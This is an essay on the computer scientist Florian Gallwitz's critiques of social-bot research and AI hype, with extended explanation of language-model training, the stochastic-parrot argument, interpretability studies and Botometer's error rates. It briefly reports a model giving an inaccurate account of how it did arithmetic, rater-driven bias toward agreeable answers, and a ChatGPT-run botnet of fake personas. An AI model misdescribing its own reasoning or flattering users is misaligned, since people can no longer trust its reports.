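# Florian Gallwitz on ChatGPT, Language Models and AI Hype

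## Who Florian Gallwitz is and what he has said about AI

Florian Gallwitz is a German computer scientist and professor of media informatics at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, a university of applied sciences. He worked first on speech recognition, then on telephone dialogue systems and image analysis. Since December 2018 he has publicly argued against claims about artificial intelligence that he considers exaggerated. He has mostly disputed the existence of "social bots", automated social media accounts that supposedly pass for people and sway political debate. The Science Media Center, a German organisation that supplies journalists with scientific comment, lists him as one of its experts in the profile *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz*. The profile does not name the subjects on which he has advised.

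ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI presented on 30 November 2022, as Drösser (2024) recounts in *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?*, a book on AI and the German language. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of a word. Some critics argue that such a program produces likely text and therefore understands nothing. No statement by Gallwitz about ChatGPT or the models behind it, from 2022 or later, can be traced, so that argument must be attributed to the critics who published it. It is unknown whether the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed his mind.

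### Speech recognition and early language models

Gallwitz was working on language models a quarter of a century before ChatGPT. The bibliography page *Florian Gallwitz* lists at least 31 papers from 1996 to 2022. Two of the first are *Combining stochastic and linguistic language models for recognition of spontaneous speech* (1996) and *Rational interpolation of maximum likelihood predictors in stochastic language modeling* (1997). His doctoral thesis at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, *Integrated stochastic models for spontaneous speech recognition* (2002), belongs to the same line of work.

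A speech recogniser of that period took a sound signal X and looked for the most probable word sequence W. By Bayes' rule, this is the W with the highest value of P(X | W) × P(W). An acoustic model estimated P(X | W), the probability of the sounds given the words. The language model estimated only P(W), the probability that anyone would say those words at all. The recogniser needed P(W) to tell "their house" from "there house", because the two sound the same.

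To compute P(W), the model multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it. Typical systems of the 1990s used only the previous one or two words and estimated the probabilities by counting. If "flight to" occurs 200 times in the training text and "flight to Nuremberg" 10 times, the estimate for "Nuremberg" after "flight to" is 10/200, or 0.05. This is the maximum likelihood estimate named in the 1997 title. It gives probability zero to any three-word sequence that never occurs in the training text, so the recogniser will never output that sequence, however clearly the caller speaks. The usual fix is interpolation, which mixes the estimate based on two preceding words with those based on one and on none, so that a rare but sensible phrase keeps some probability.

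The language model behind ChatGPT also estimates the probability of the next unit given the units before it. It uses a neural network instead of a table of counts, and its context can span thousands of tokens, compared with two words in the older models. Gallwitz therefore knew the principle from working with it, long before most of the people who now write about it. That experience does not settle what the newer systems can do. Someone who has seen models fail with only two words of context has good reason to doubt grand claims, but may also underrate what changes when the context and the training text grow by many orders of magnitude.

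*A hybrid approach to spoken dialogue understanding: prosody, statistics and partial parsing*, another early paper, appeared in 1999 (prosody is the melody and rhythm of speech). In research on spoken dialogue systems, "understanding" means turning a caller's sentence into the few details the system needs, such as a destination and a departure time. It doesn't imply that the machine grasps anything the way a person does.

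In 2004 Gallwitz published on his experience with commercial telephone dialogue systems. His later papers are mostly about images and robots: a walking robot that avoids obstacles while keeping its balance, a low-cost quadrotor that follows a person, and, in 2018, the automatic classification of defective solar cells from pictures of the light they give off under current. Automatic image classification is a standard use of machine learning, so Gallwitz builds with the technology himself as well as criticising claims about it.

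### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Gallwitz's public role began in December 2018, when German media reported an unpublished study by the Berlin company Botswatch that attributed 28 percent of tweets about the United Nations migration pact to social bots. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, Gallwitz (2020) recounted that his training in pattern recognition and dialogue systems made him suspicious. Finding such bots would be a classic pattern recognition problem, and building one would require a dialogue system that could converse convincingly with people. He knew how hard it was to build such a system, and said so in several press and radio interviews that month.

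He repeated the point on 3 June 2019 in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an opinion piece written with the data journalist Michael Kreil for a briefing service of the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Given the state of "so-called 'artificial intelligence'", they wrote, it would be surprising if a program could discuss current politics and be hard to tell from a human. Chatbots at the time could struggle even to make an appointment. They added drily that whoever had built the bots must be far ahead of researchers and technology companies worldwide.

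The fullest account of his views on conversational AI is his written statement of 14 February 2020. Its file name suggests that it was for an inquiry on AI, apparently the German parliament's commission at the time. One of the inquiry's questions was how much AI there is in social bots. Gallwitz answered that every supposed social bot he had investigated was an account run by a human, so he could only imagine what it would take to build one, reasoning from the chatbots he knew.

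He wrote that customer service chatbots still took a great deal of manual work. When users can type freely, the number of possible inputs is enormous, and even for a very narrow subject, developers need repeated rounds of building and user testing to bring it roughly under control. "Maschinelle Lernverfahren helfen hierbei kaum" ("machine learning methods hardly help here"), he wrote. The finished system can do little more than pass a customer to the right adviser or fill in a form with a customer number or a flight number. He described a sensible political discussion with such a program as "fernab der Realität" ("far removed from reality").

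His example was Mitsuku, which by his account had won the award for the world's best chatbot in each of the previous five years. Its programmer had spent 13 years on it and written 350,000 lines of code, but it still tended to stop seeming human at the first slightly deeper question. It was also built for harmless small talk, not politics. If many bots like it appeared on Twitter, Twitter could spot them easily because their replies would soon repeat word for word. A bot that needed weeks of development for a topical debate would also be ready only after the debate was over.

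Gallwitz also addressed a counterargument from Dirk Helbing, a professor at ETH Zürich, who had suggested that the unknown operators might have technology far beyond what the public and the big American internet companies knew. Gallwitz thought this deserved no serious discussion. He attributed the belief in social bots partly to unrealistic ideas about AI, and wrote that the state of conversation between humans and machines was "maßlos überschätzt" ("wildly overestimated").

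This was a fair description of the products then on sale. Siri, Alexa and the service bots depended on patterns that someone had programmed in advance. The statement's weak point is the assumption that conversation on a wide range of subjects would keep requiring such handwork. OpenAI had already released GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, in 2019. Less than three years after the statement, ChatGPT could discuss politics without a programmer having written its replies. His remark that machine learning hardly helps has turned out to be the least accurate part of the statement. His case against chatbots was about what they could do and how much labour they required, and it does not depend on whether a program that converses well also understands what it writes.

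### The "KI" thread of 2021

Gallwitz's best-known jab at the term "KI", the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence, came in a Twitter thread that survives as a copy on a repost site. The copy's date has to be inferred from the hashtag #GERFRA, which points to the Germany–France match at the European football championship on 15 June 2021.

Gallwitz saw a report that Twitter automatically penalised users who combined the monkey emoji with football hashtags, and he tried it himself. He reported that Twitter stood by its decision, and he suspected that it rejected appeals automatically too. He advised readers to laugh at anyone who seriously calls current technology "KI".

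A platform has a reason to watch for that combination, because racists send the monkey emoji to Black footballers. The joke works because a filter that reacts only to the symbol cannot tell abuse from a test. It is weak evidence about AI, because an outsider cannot see whether Twitter used a trained classifier or a simple list of forbidden combinations, and a list would not be evidence of what machine learning can do. Gallwitz was also guessing that a machine handled the appeal. The thread fits his earlier habit of writing "so-called" before "artificial intelligence", but its target is automated moderation, and it has no bearing on programs that generate text.

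On 30 December 2021 he returned to his main subject with *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, an English-language talk on the online channel ChaosZone TV. The talk's announcement called the methods of that research "pseudoscientific".

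## Whether language models only generate likely text

Developers first train a modern language model to predict the next token, then train it further on goals other than prediction. Because of this further training, the claim that the model only generates likely text depends on what "likely" means.

### How a model picks the next token

The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the tokens so far and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

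Suppose the text so far is "The flight goes to" and the only possible next tokens are "Nuremberg" with a score of 2, "Hamburg" with 1 and "Oslo" with 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. These depend only on the differences between scores, so a token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable.

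The program can now take the most likely token every time, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case "Oslo" comes up about once in eleven tries. Developers often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The program divides the scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of "Nuremberg" to 87 percent. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The German essay *KI genauso anders wie wir* (2025) calls it almost magical that such a simple loop leads to a sensible reply.

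In the first stage of training, the text supplies the right answer. If the real sentence went on with "Hamburg", the training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that the score of "Hamburg" rises in proportion to 0.76, the difference between 1 and the probability the network gave it. The scores of "Nuremberg" and "Oslo" fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. The procedure repeats this over an enormous amount of text. It rewards good probabilities but does not specify how the network should compute them, and most of the dispute about understanding is about that computation.

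### What later training adds

After this stage, a model simply continues text. Given a question, it may add three more questions instead of answering it, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict these judgements, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This makes the model much more helpful, but raters also tend to like confident and agreeable answers, and the model can pick up that bias.

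Training needs no human judge when a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems. The model attempts a problem, the program tests the result, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that passed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) links the multi-step problem solving of recent "reasoning models" to this kind of training at large scale, combined with search while the model works on an answer.

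After all this training, a model still outputs probabilities for tokens, but they no longer estimate what a typical writer would put next. A step that tends to lead to correct solutions can become probable even if hardly anyone has ever written it down. So "it generates likely text" is still trivially true of the last step in every chatbot, but as a description of what the training selected for, it fits the models of 2020 much better than those of 2026.

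### The octopus and the parrot

The most careful version of the text-generator argument predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning anything observable about it, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, has no way to learn meaning. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand is to get from e to i. Intents concern something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. A language model's training data contain the expressions but none of the intents, so the pairs can't be learned from the data. Bender and Koller made the same claim about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across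 its uses.

Their thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at statistics, and it gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, since those replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B often said in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this reply, but only because she assumes that its sender has intentions and she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot send anything useful.

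Bender and Koller gave the bear question to the language model GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They also cited experiments on BERT, a Google language model of the time. BERT did strikingly well on a test of argument comprehension because it relied on words that tended to accompany the right answers. Its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added examples that negated part of the original ones.

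The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first predicts that a system trained on form alone will fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect its sentences to the world. That prediction now looks wrong, at least for written tests. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and would give detailed suggestions for the catapult. The second claim is about what the word "understand" requires. Bender and Koller define understanding as involving a link to something outside language, so good answers cannot refute this claim. They relied on Stevan Harnad's earlier point that nobody who lacks Chinese could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone.

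Their definition of a language model as a system trained only to predict strings also limits the argument. A chatbot trained on human ratings has received a signal about whether its answers served what people wanted, and many current models also take in pictures. A defender can fairly reply that marking the better of two answers conveys very little about a person's intent, but this changes a claim about what is impossible in principle into a question of how much signal is enough, which only experiments can settle.

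*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, 2021) gave the argument its slogan. It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how they combine, without any reference to meaning. The paper warns that people tend to read meaning into text where there is none, which can mislead both researchers and the public. *Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat*, a German text with a similar view, compares neural networks to the statistical models that forecast a child's success at school from social circumstances, and attributes the networks' complexity mostly to their size.

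In his 2020 statement, Gallwitz does not draw conclusions about meaning from form or infer parroting from prediction. The argument that makes these inferences is weakest in its use of the word "stitching", because a purely statistical program may still have to work out a great deal about a subject to predict the next word well.

### What researchers found inside the networks

The board game Othello offers a clean test of this. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to the follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the model's vocabulary had 60 tokens,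 one for each square where a player can place a disc. The follow-up used a version trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves, so the model had no strategy to copy.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to determine the state of every square from the numbers inside Othello-GPT. The probe succeeded, although the model had never received a board. Because a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information, the researchers changed the internal numbers until the probe's output matched a different board. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board, which showed that the model used its representation of the board in making its predictions.

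The 2023 follow-up found that a much simpler probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

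These experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next token can store more than surface patterns of tokens. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who can accept that the network contains something with the structure of an Othello board and still ask what connects it to boards, discs or anyone's wish to win. Othello is also an unusually easy case because the moves so far completely determine the position, whereas a text gives a partial and often false record of the world it describes. Li and colleagues left open whether similar representations occur in more complex natural language tasks.

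In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to a given output. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and from there arrived at Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. In rhyming couplets, although the model outputs one token at a time, it activated candidate rhyme words before it began the second line and then wrote the line to end with one of them.

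One of their findings supports the opposite view. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate computation of the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was likely text about addition and did not match the process, so a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence for either view. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results establish that intermediate steps like "Texas" occur, but not how much of the model's behaviour works that way.

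### Emergent abilities

If language models can acquire such inner machinery, it matters whether anyone can predict when they will. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. This gave enthusiasts an argument that larger models would gain unexpected abilities. It also challenged sceptics who concluded from current models' failure at a task that the approach itself was at fault.

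Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how performance is measured. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model with 80 percent accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 11 percent of the time, because 0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107. That rises to 35 percent when accuracy per token is 90 percent, and to 90 percent when it is 99 percent.

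| Accuracy per token | Whole ten-token answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise smoothly from one model to the next while the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who plots only whole answers will report that a new ability appeared suddenly, even though the models improved steadily.

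This explains some of the reported jumps but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) contains a counterexample, a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Below that number, no measure will show gradual progress toward success. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities reports that smoother measures flatten some jumps but not others. Some of the remaining jumps show up when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points and the results fall into two clusters instead of spreading around an average.

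The jumps are still important despite this calculation. Someone who asks for a telephone number needs every digit, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to them. Schaeffer's point is about prediction. It makes abilities that seem to appear from nowhere less mysterious, and it also gives reason to doubt that a score near zero means a model has made no progress.

### Reasoning from puzzles to proofs

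The same measurement problem arose in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of varying size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Including the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason.

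Critics objected to the scoring, which required the model to write out every move. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions would not fit into the permitted output, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about impossible puzzles is still valid, as is the point that knowing a procedure differs from executing it a thousand times without error. The output limit does not explain every failure, since some models failed on puzzles whose solutions fit well within it. The Apple study is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long mechanical procedures, but much weaker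 evidence that they could not reason.

Sixteen months later OpenAI published a far harder test case, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a solver assigns colours to points. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than a tiny share. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof gives a fast procedure for translating any formula of 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into such a puzzle. A formula with a solution becomes a puzzle of the first kind, and a formula without one becomes a puzzle of the second.

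An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, which the company published on 6 October 2026 with hundreds of other results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The proof also exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, reports that the Lean version runs to 475 files, covers the full statement and proves several major earlier theorems from scratch.

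Text that merely sounds like mathematics does not pass such a check. Long correct proofs are also good evidence that current models can notice and repair mistakes in their written reasoning. If no error could be corrected, as the calculation for the ten-token answer assumes, a model with 99.99 percent accuracy per token would produce a flawless text of 100,000 tokens only about once in 22,000 attempts.

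The proof also counts against the idea that language models only stitch text together. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new and bizarre code (a scheme for representing data with redundancy) in the proof. The paper was so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it. Aaronson added that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had been understood by any human yet. The following month, after Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, Aaronson joked about the parrot slogan in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many readers missed the irony and defended the models.

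A checked proof of a famous conjecture is strong evidence of ability, but not necessarily of understanding. Lean itself illustrates the difference, since it confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules without understanding what the lines are about. People still have to read the formal statement to judge whether it expresses the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind, as Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative for formal mathematics, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Bender and Koller could therefore reply that the model has excelled in a domain where an unusual amount can be done through form. That reply is consistent, but if inventing a new construction and using it correctly through a long argument does not count as understanding in mathematics, the word no longer refers to most of what teachers test for when they ask whether a student has understood.

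Much easier questions provide evidence on the other side. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models had to be right over repeated tries and across the variants, the average of the five fell to 86 percent, and one of the weaker models scored 19 percent.

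Part of that drop comes from requiring every answer to be correct. If each answer independently has a 97 percent chance of being correct, four are all correct about 89 percent of the time, and sixteen only 61 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam measures performance on known weak spots, not the error rate on easy questions in general. Even so, the pattern is unlike human competence, because someone who can count the mugs in one picture can count them in the next and rarely needs several attempts.

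Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions whose answers no model could have copied from its training text, so the failures do not revive the claim that language models only parrot that text. They do count against the idea that a model that can prove deep theorems must also understand simple things as a person does. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. An argument about training on text alone gives no basis for predicting how well a model reads pictures.

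## His criticism of the media, from social bots to ChatGPT

Gallwitz's most fully documented criticism of journalists concerns social bots. After the American election of 2016, newspapers in many countries reported that large numbers of automated accounts were swaying votes and debates on migration, climate and vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil looked up the accounts behind such reports and found that most of them belonged to ordinary people.

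For his search, Gallwitz used a definition from the German parliament's office of technology assessment. By that definition, he wrote in his 2020 statement, a social bot interacts with users automatically, pretends to be a real person and tries to influence opinion. He would have accepted even a program that only retweets posts containing certain keywords as meeting the first condition.

### How Botometer scores an account

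Most of the studies relied on Botometer, a detection tool developed by American university researchers. In *Botometer 101*, the developers' guide for social scientists, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) warn that deceptive bots can manipulate debates on elections and public health.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) explains that Botometer computes more than 1,000 features of an account, such as its age, how often it tweets and the kinds of words it uses. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort the account by a series of simple questions, turns these features into a score. The website shows the score on a scale from 0 to 5, and most studies count every account above 2.5 as a bot.

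The trees learn their questions from labelled accounts. In 2019 the training data held 57,155 accounts labelled "bot" and 30,853 labelled "human". The largest group of "bots" came from a collection of spam accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the people who collected them had never claimed that they were automated. Many other labels apparently came from laypeople, who may have gone by signs like a missing profile picture. A detector trained on such data learns to recognise old spam or accounts that look the way people imagine bots, which need not be automated.

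### Why a count of flagged accounts misleads

Even a decent bot detector gives a bad count when bots are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots. A detector that catches 80 percent of bots finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 people, it adds 495 false positives, for a total of 575 flagged accounts, 86 percent of which belong to people. A study that counts every flagged account as a bot will report 5.75 percent bots, when the true figure is 1 percent. On a platform with no bots, the same detector would still flag 500 of 10,000 accounts, and the study would report 5 percent.

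Gallwitz and Kreil add a more general objection. If x stands for an account's features, the best possible classifier answers "bot" only when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human).

Here p(Bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, which is what the studies were meant to measure. Changing the threshold amounts to assuming a different share, so researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. Botometer's ordinary score is based on a share of about half. A second, more cautious score uses 15 percent, a figure that came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked by hand.

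The objection is right about raw counts, but it is an overstatement that such a tool can hardly be expected to measure the share of bots. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. In the example, this gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1 percent, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If that rate is set at 4 percent instead of 5, the result is 2.3 percent.

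So the correction needs an accurate error rate for the very group under study, and Botometer's varied enormously. Gallwitz and Kreil ran it on accounts that people certainly operated:

| Group | Date of test | Wrongly flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |
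| Staff of UN Women | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |

They suspect that the tool's results for members of Congress improved so much because the developers had added those members to the training data as examples of humans. The tool also missed 36 percent of the real bots in one collection and 61 percent in another.

### What they found on the lists

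The first study Gallwitz and Kreil checked was by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, who had reported that social bots made up 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of seven German parties during the 2017 election campaign. That would be about 83,000 accounts. When asked for examples, Keller named four. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2019 that all four belonged to German businesses, had nothing to do with politics and showed no sign of automation.

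They repeated the study in May 2019 without the original list. They found 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once and applied Keller and Klinger's unusually strict threshold of 3.8. Botometer scored 270,572 of them, or 51.8 percent, above it. Taken at face value, this result meant that the share of bots had grown fivefold in 20 months.

Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They read the tweets and the exchanges with other users, looked for unusual timing and checked which programs had sent the tweets. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and a test showed that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet close to the maximum score. One of these supposed bots was a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer.

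They concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the parties' followers was zero. That is reasonable, but a sample of 109 is too small to rule out a few thousand. If about 7,300 of the flagged accounts (2.7 percent) had been bots, a sample of this size would still include none of them one time in twenty. The check also concerned Botometer's output in 2019, not the accounts that Keller and Klinger had counted in 2017.

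The second check avoids that problem, because Adam Dunn and his colleagues handed over their list. They had studied vaccine-critical tweets in the United States and concluded that bots played only a limited role, but they had still classed 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil checked every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in total, of which 11 no longer existed. People ran 116 of the remaining 121 without any sign of automation. They included several paediatricians and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The other five accounts used some automation, for example to post job openings, and none spread criticism of vaccines.

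The 11 missing accounts leave some uncertainty, since Twitter deletes bots. But even if all 11 had been bots, 88 percent of the sample would still have been people.

Two other teams got similar results when they checked Botometer by hand. In a sample of 500 accounts from the debate on masks, it flagged 29 as bots, but the researchers found none among the 500. In a study of attitudes to vaccines, it flagged 68 of 675 accounts, and only one of those was automated. These checks are strong evidence because neither team had set out to discredit the tool.

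### What the press made of it

In his statement, Gallwitz accused the media of "anhaltende Falschberichterstattung" ("persistent false reporting") about social bots. He supported this with specific cases and was right about most of them.

Botswatch, the company whose figure of 28 percent had first made Gallwitz suspicious, refused to name any of the accounts it had counted as bots. It cited data privacy, which does not normally apply to computer programs. In November 2019 the London *Times* reported that an army of Twitter bots was following Nicola Sturgeon and other politicians. According to Gallwitz, the evidence was that the account names ended in eight digits. Twitter itself added such digits to most new account names, so someone who registered as Hans Meier might become @Hans28345136 and keep that name unless he changed it.

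During a Canadian election campaign, newspapers and television called a Twitter user a bot. Gallwitz contacted her and learned that she had a YouTube channel where she appeared in person and mocked the accusation. Another supposed Canadian bot was a pensioner whose profile gave his real name and accurately described his career. A reporter could have settled both cases with a message or a short search.

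He also thought the word "bot" had become a way to dehumanise political opponents. On 13 February 2020, the day before he signed his statement, the Social Democrats in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia tweeted that the far-right AfD was attacking them with "fake bots" that used pictures of dogs. Gallwitz searched for the attack and found one critical comment on Facebook, from a woman with a dog as her profile picture.

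More broadly, he charged that the media spread the idea without restraint and that much of the public accepted it uncritically. This was somewhat unfair even then. *Der Tagesspiegel* had published his own opinion piece. A list of bot headlines on Tiny Subversions, the website of the bot maker Darius Kazemi, shows that *The Washington Post* changed a November 2017 headline from a statement that bots might be involved in an election to a question about them. Four months after Gallwitz's statement, *The New York Times* covered the doubts at length in an article by Roberts (2020), *Who's a Bot?* Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) quoted the article's interview with Jonas Kaiser, who with Adrian Rauchfleisch had found the field's "gold standard" tool unreliable, more so over time and in languages other than English. Still, a sceptical article in the science pages does not correct earlier news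 reports, and many people who read the 28 percent figure will never have seen one.

Gallwitz is least convincing on motives. He compared the belief in social bots to the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and wrote that he could not say for certain how much of the research was incompetence and how much was deliberate deception. His main evidence of deception was that researchers seemed to know their "bots" were not bots when he asked them. This is his impression of private exchanges, which readers cannot check. His case also covers only automation. People employed to run fake accounts can manipulate a debate too, so finding a person behind an account does not show that the person is sincere.

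### The reply from bot researchers

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025), Cresci, Yang and colleagues repeatedly answer Gallwitz and Kreil by name. Two of the six, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, also wrote the Botometer guide, so the reply comes partly from the people whose tool was under attack.

Cresci and colleagues' best objection is that it is unfair to test a detector against a narrower definition of a bot than its own. They call any account a bot if software runs it wholly or partly. Gallwitz and Kreil did count as human some accounts that posted through apps, such as that of a local CDU branch, which passed on the branch's Facebook posts. Cresci and colleagues also complain that the two published no rules for labelling accounts and treated suspended accounts inconsistently.

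The broad definition of a bot changes the result less than it seems to. Among the examples that Gallwitz and Kreil describe from their sample of 109, eight had posted through another platform or a game. If all eight count as bots, about a hundred false positives are left. The broad definition also undermines the news value of the research, because headlines about armies of bots made readers think of something more sinister than a party branch that automatically reposts its messages from another platform.

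Cresci and colleagues are right that accounts of public figures, which social media teams often run, do not represent ordinary users. This objection affects the tests on Congress and Nobel laureates, but not the two samples of flagged accounts. Cresci and colleagues offer no count of their own for those samples. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil, along with another team, of training unrealistic detectors to make existing ones look bad. The 2022 paper contains no such detector, so the accusation seems to fit only the other team.

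Cresci and colleagues have good reason to object when Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed", since the two had tested only one tool. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act in step, for instance by retweeting the same posts at the same moment, which is much harder to mistake for ordinary behaviour. Cresci and colleagues cite studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and others whose findings matched removals that platforms had made independently.

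The two sides are now surprisingly close on practice. Cresci and colleagues recommend that researchers check part of every result by hand, publish their account lists where possible and test how much the threshold affects their results. They write that bot detection is nowhere near solved and that there is no scientific consensus on how much bots influence anyone. Gallwitz had been demanding much of this since 2018. The *Glossary Entry on "Social Bots"* (2025) from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, describes findings that still range from bots writing a quarter of all election-related posts to no bots at all.

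### A botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT

In 2023 Yang and Menczer published the kind of evidence that Gallwitz had asked for. They searched Twitter for phrases that ChatGPT uses when it declines a request, such as "as an AI language model", reasoning that careless operators would post them by accident. They found a network of 1,140 accounts and checked them by hand. The accounts had invented identities and stolen photographs, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious websites, many of them about cryptocurrency. Cresci and colleagues say the study led to the removal of accounts and cite it as evidence that such bots evade current detectors.

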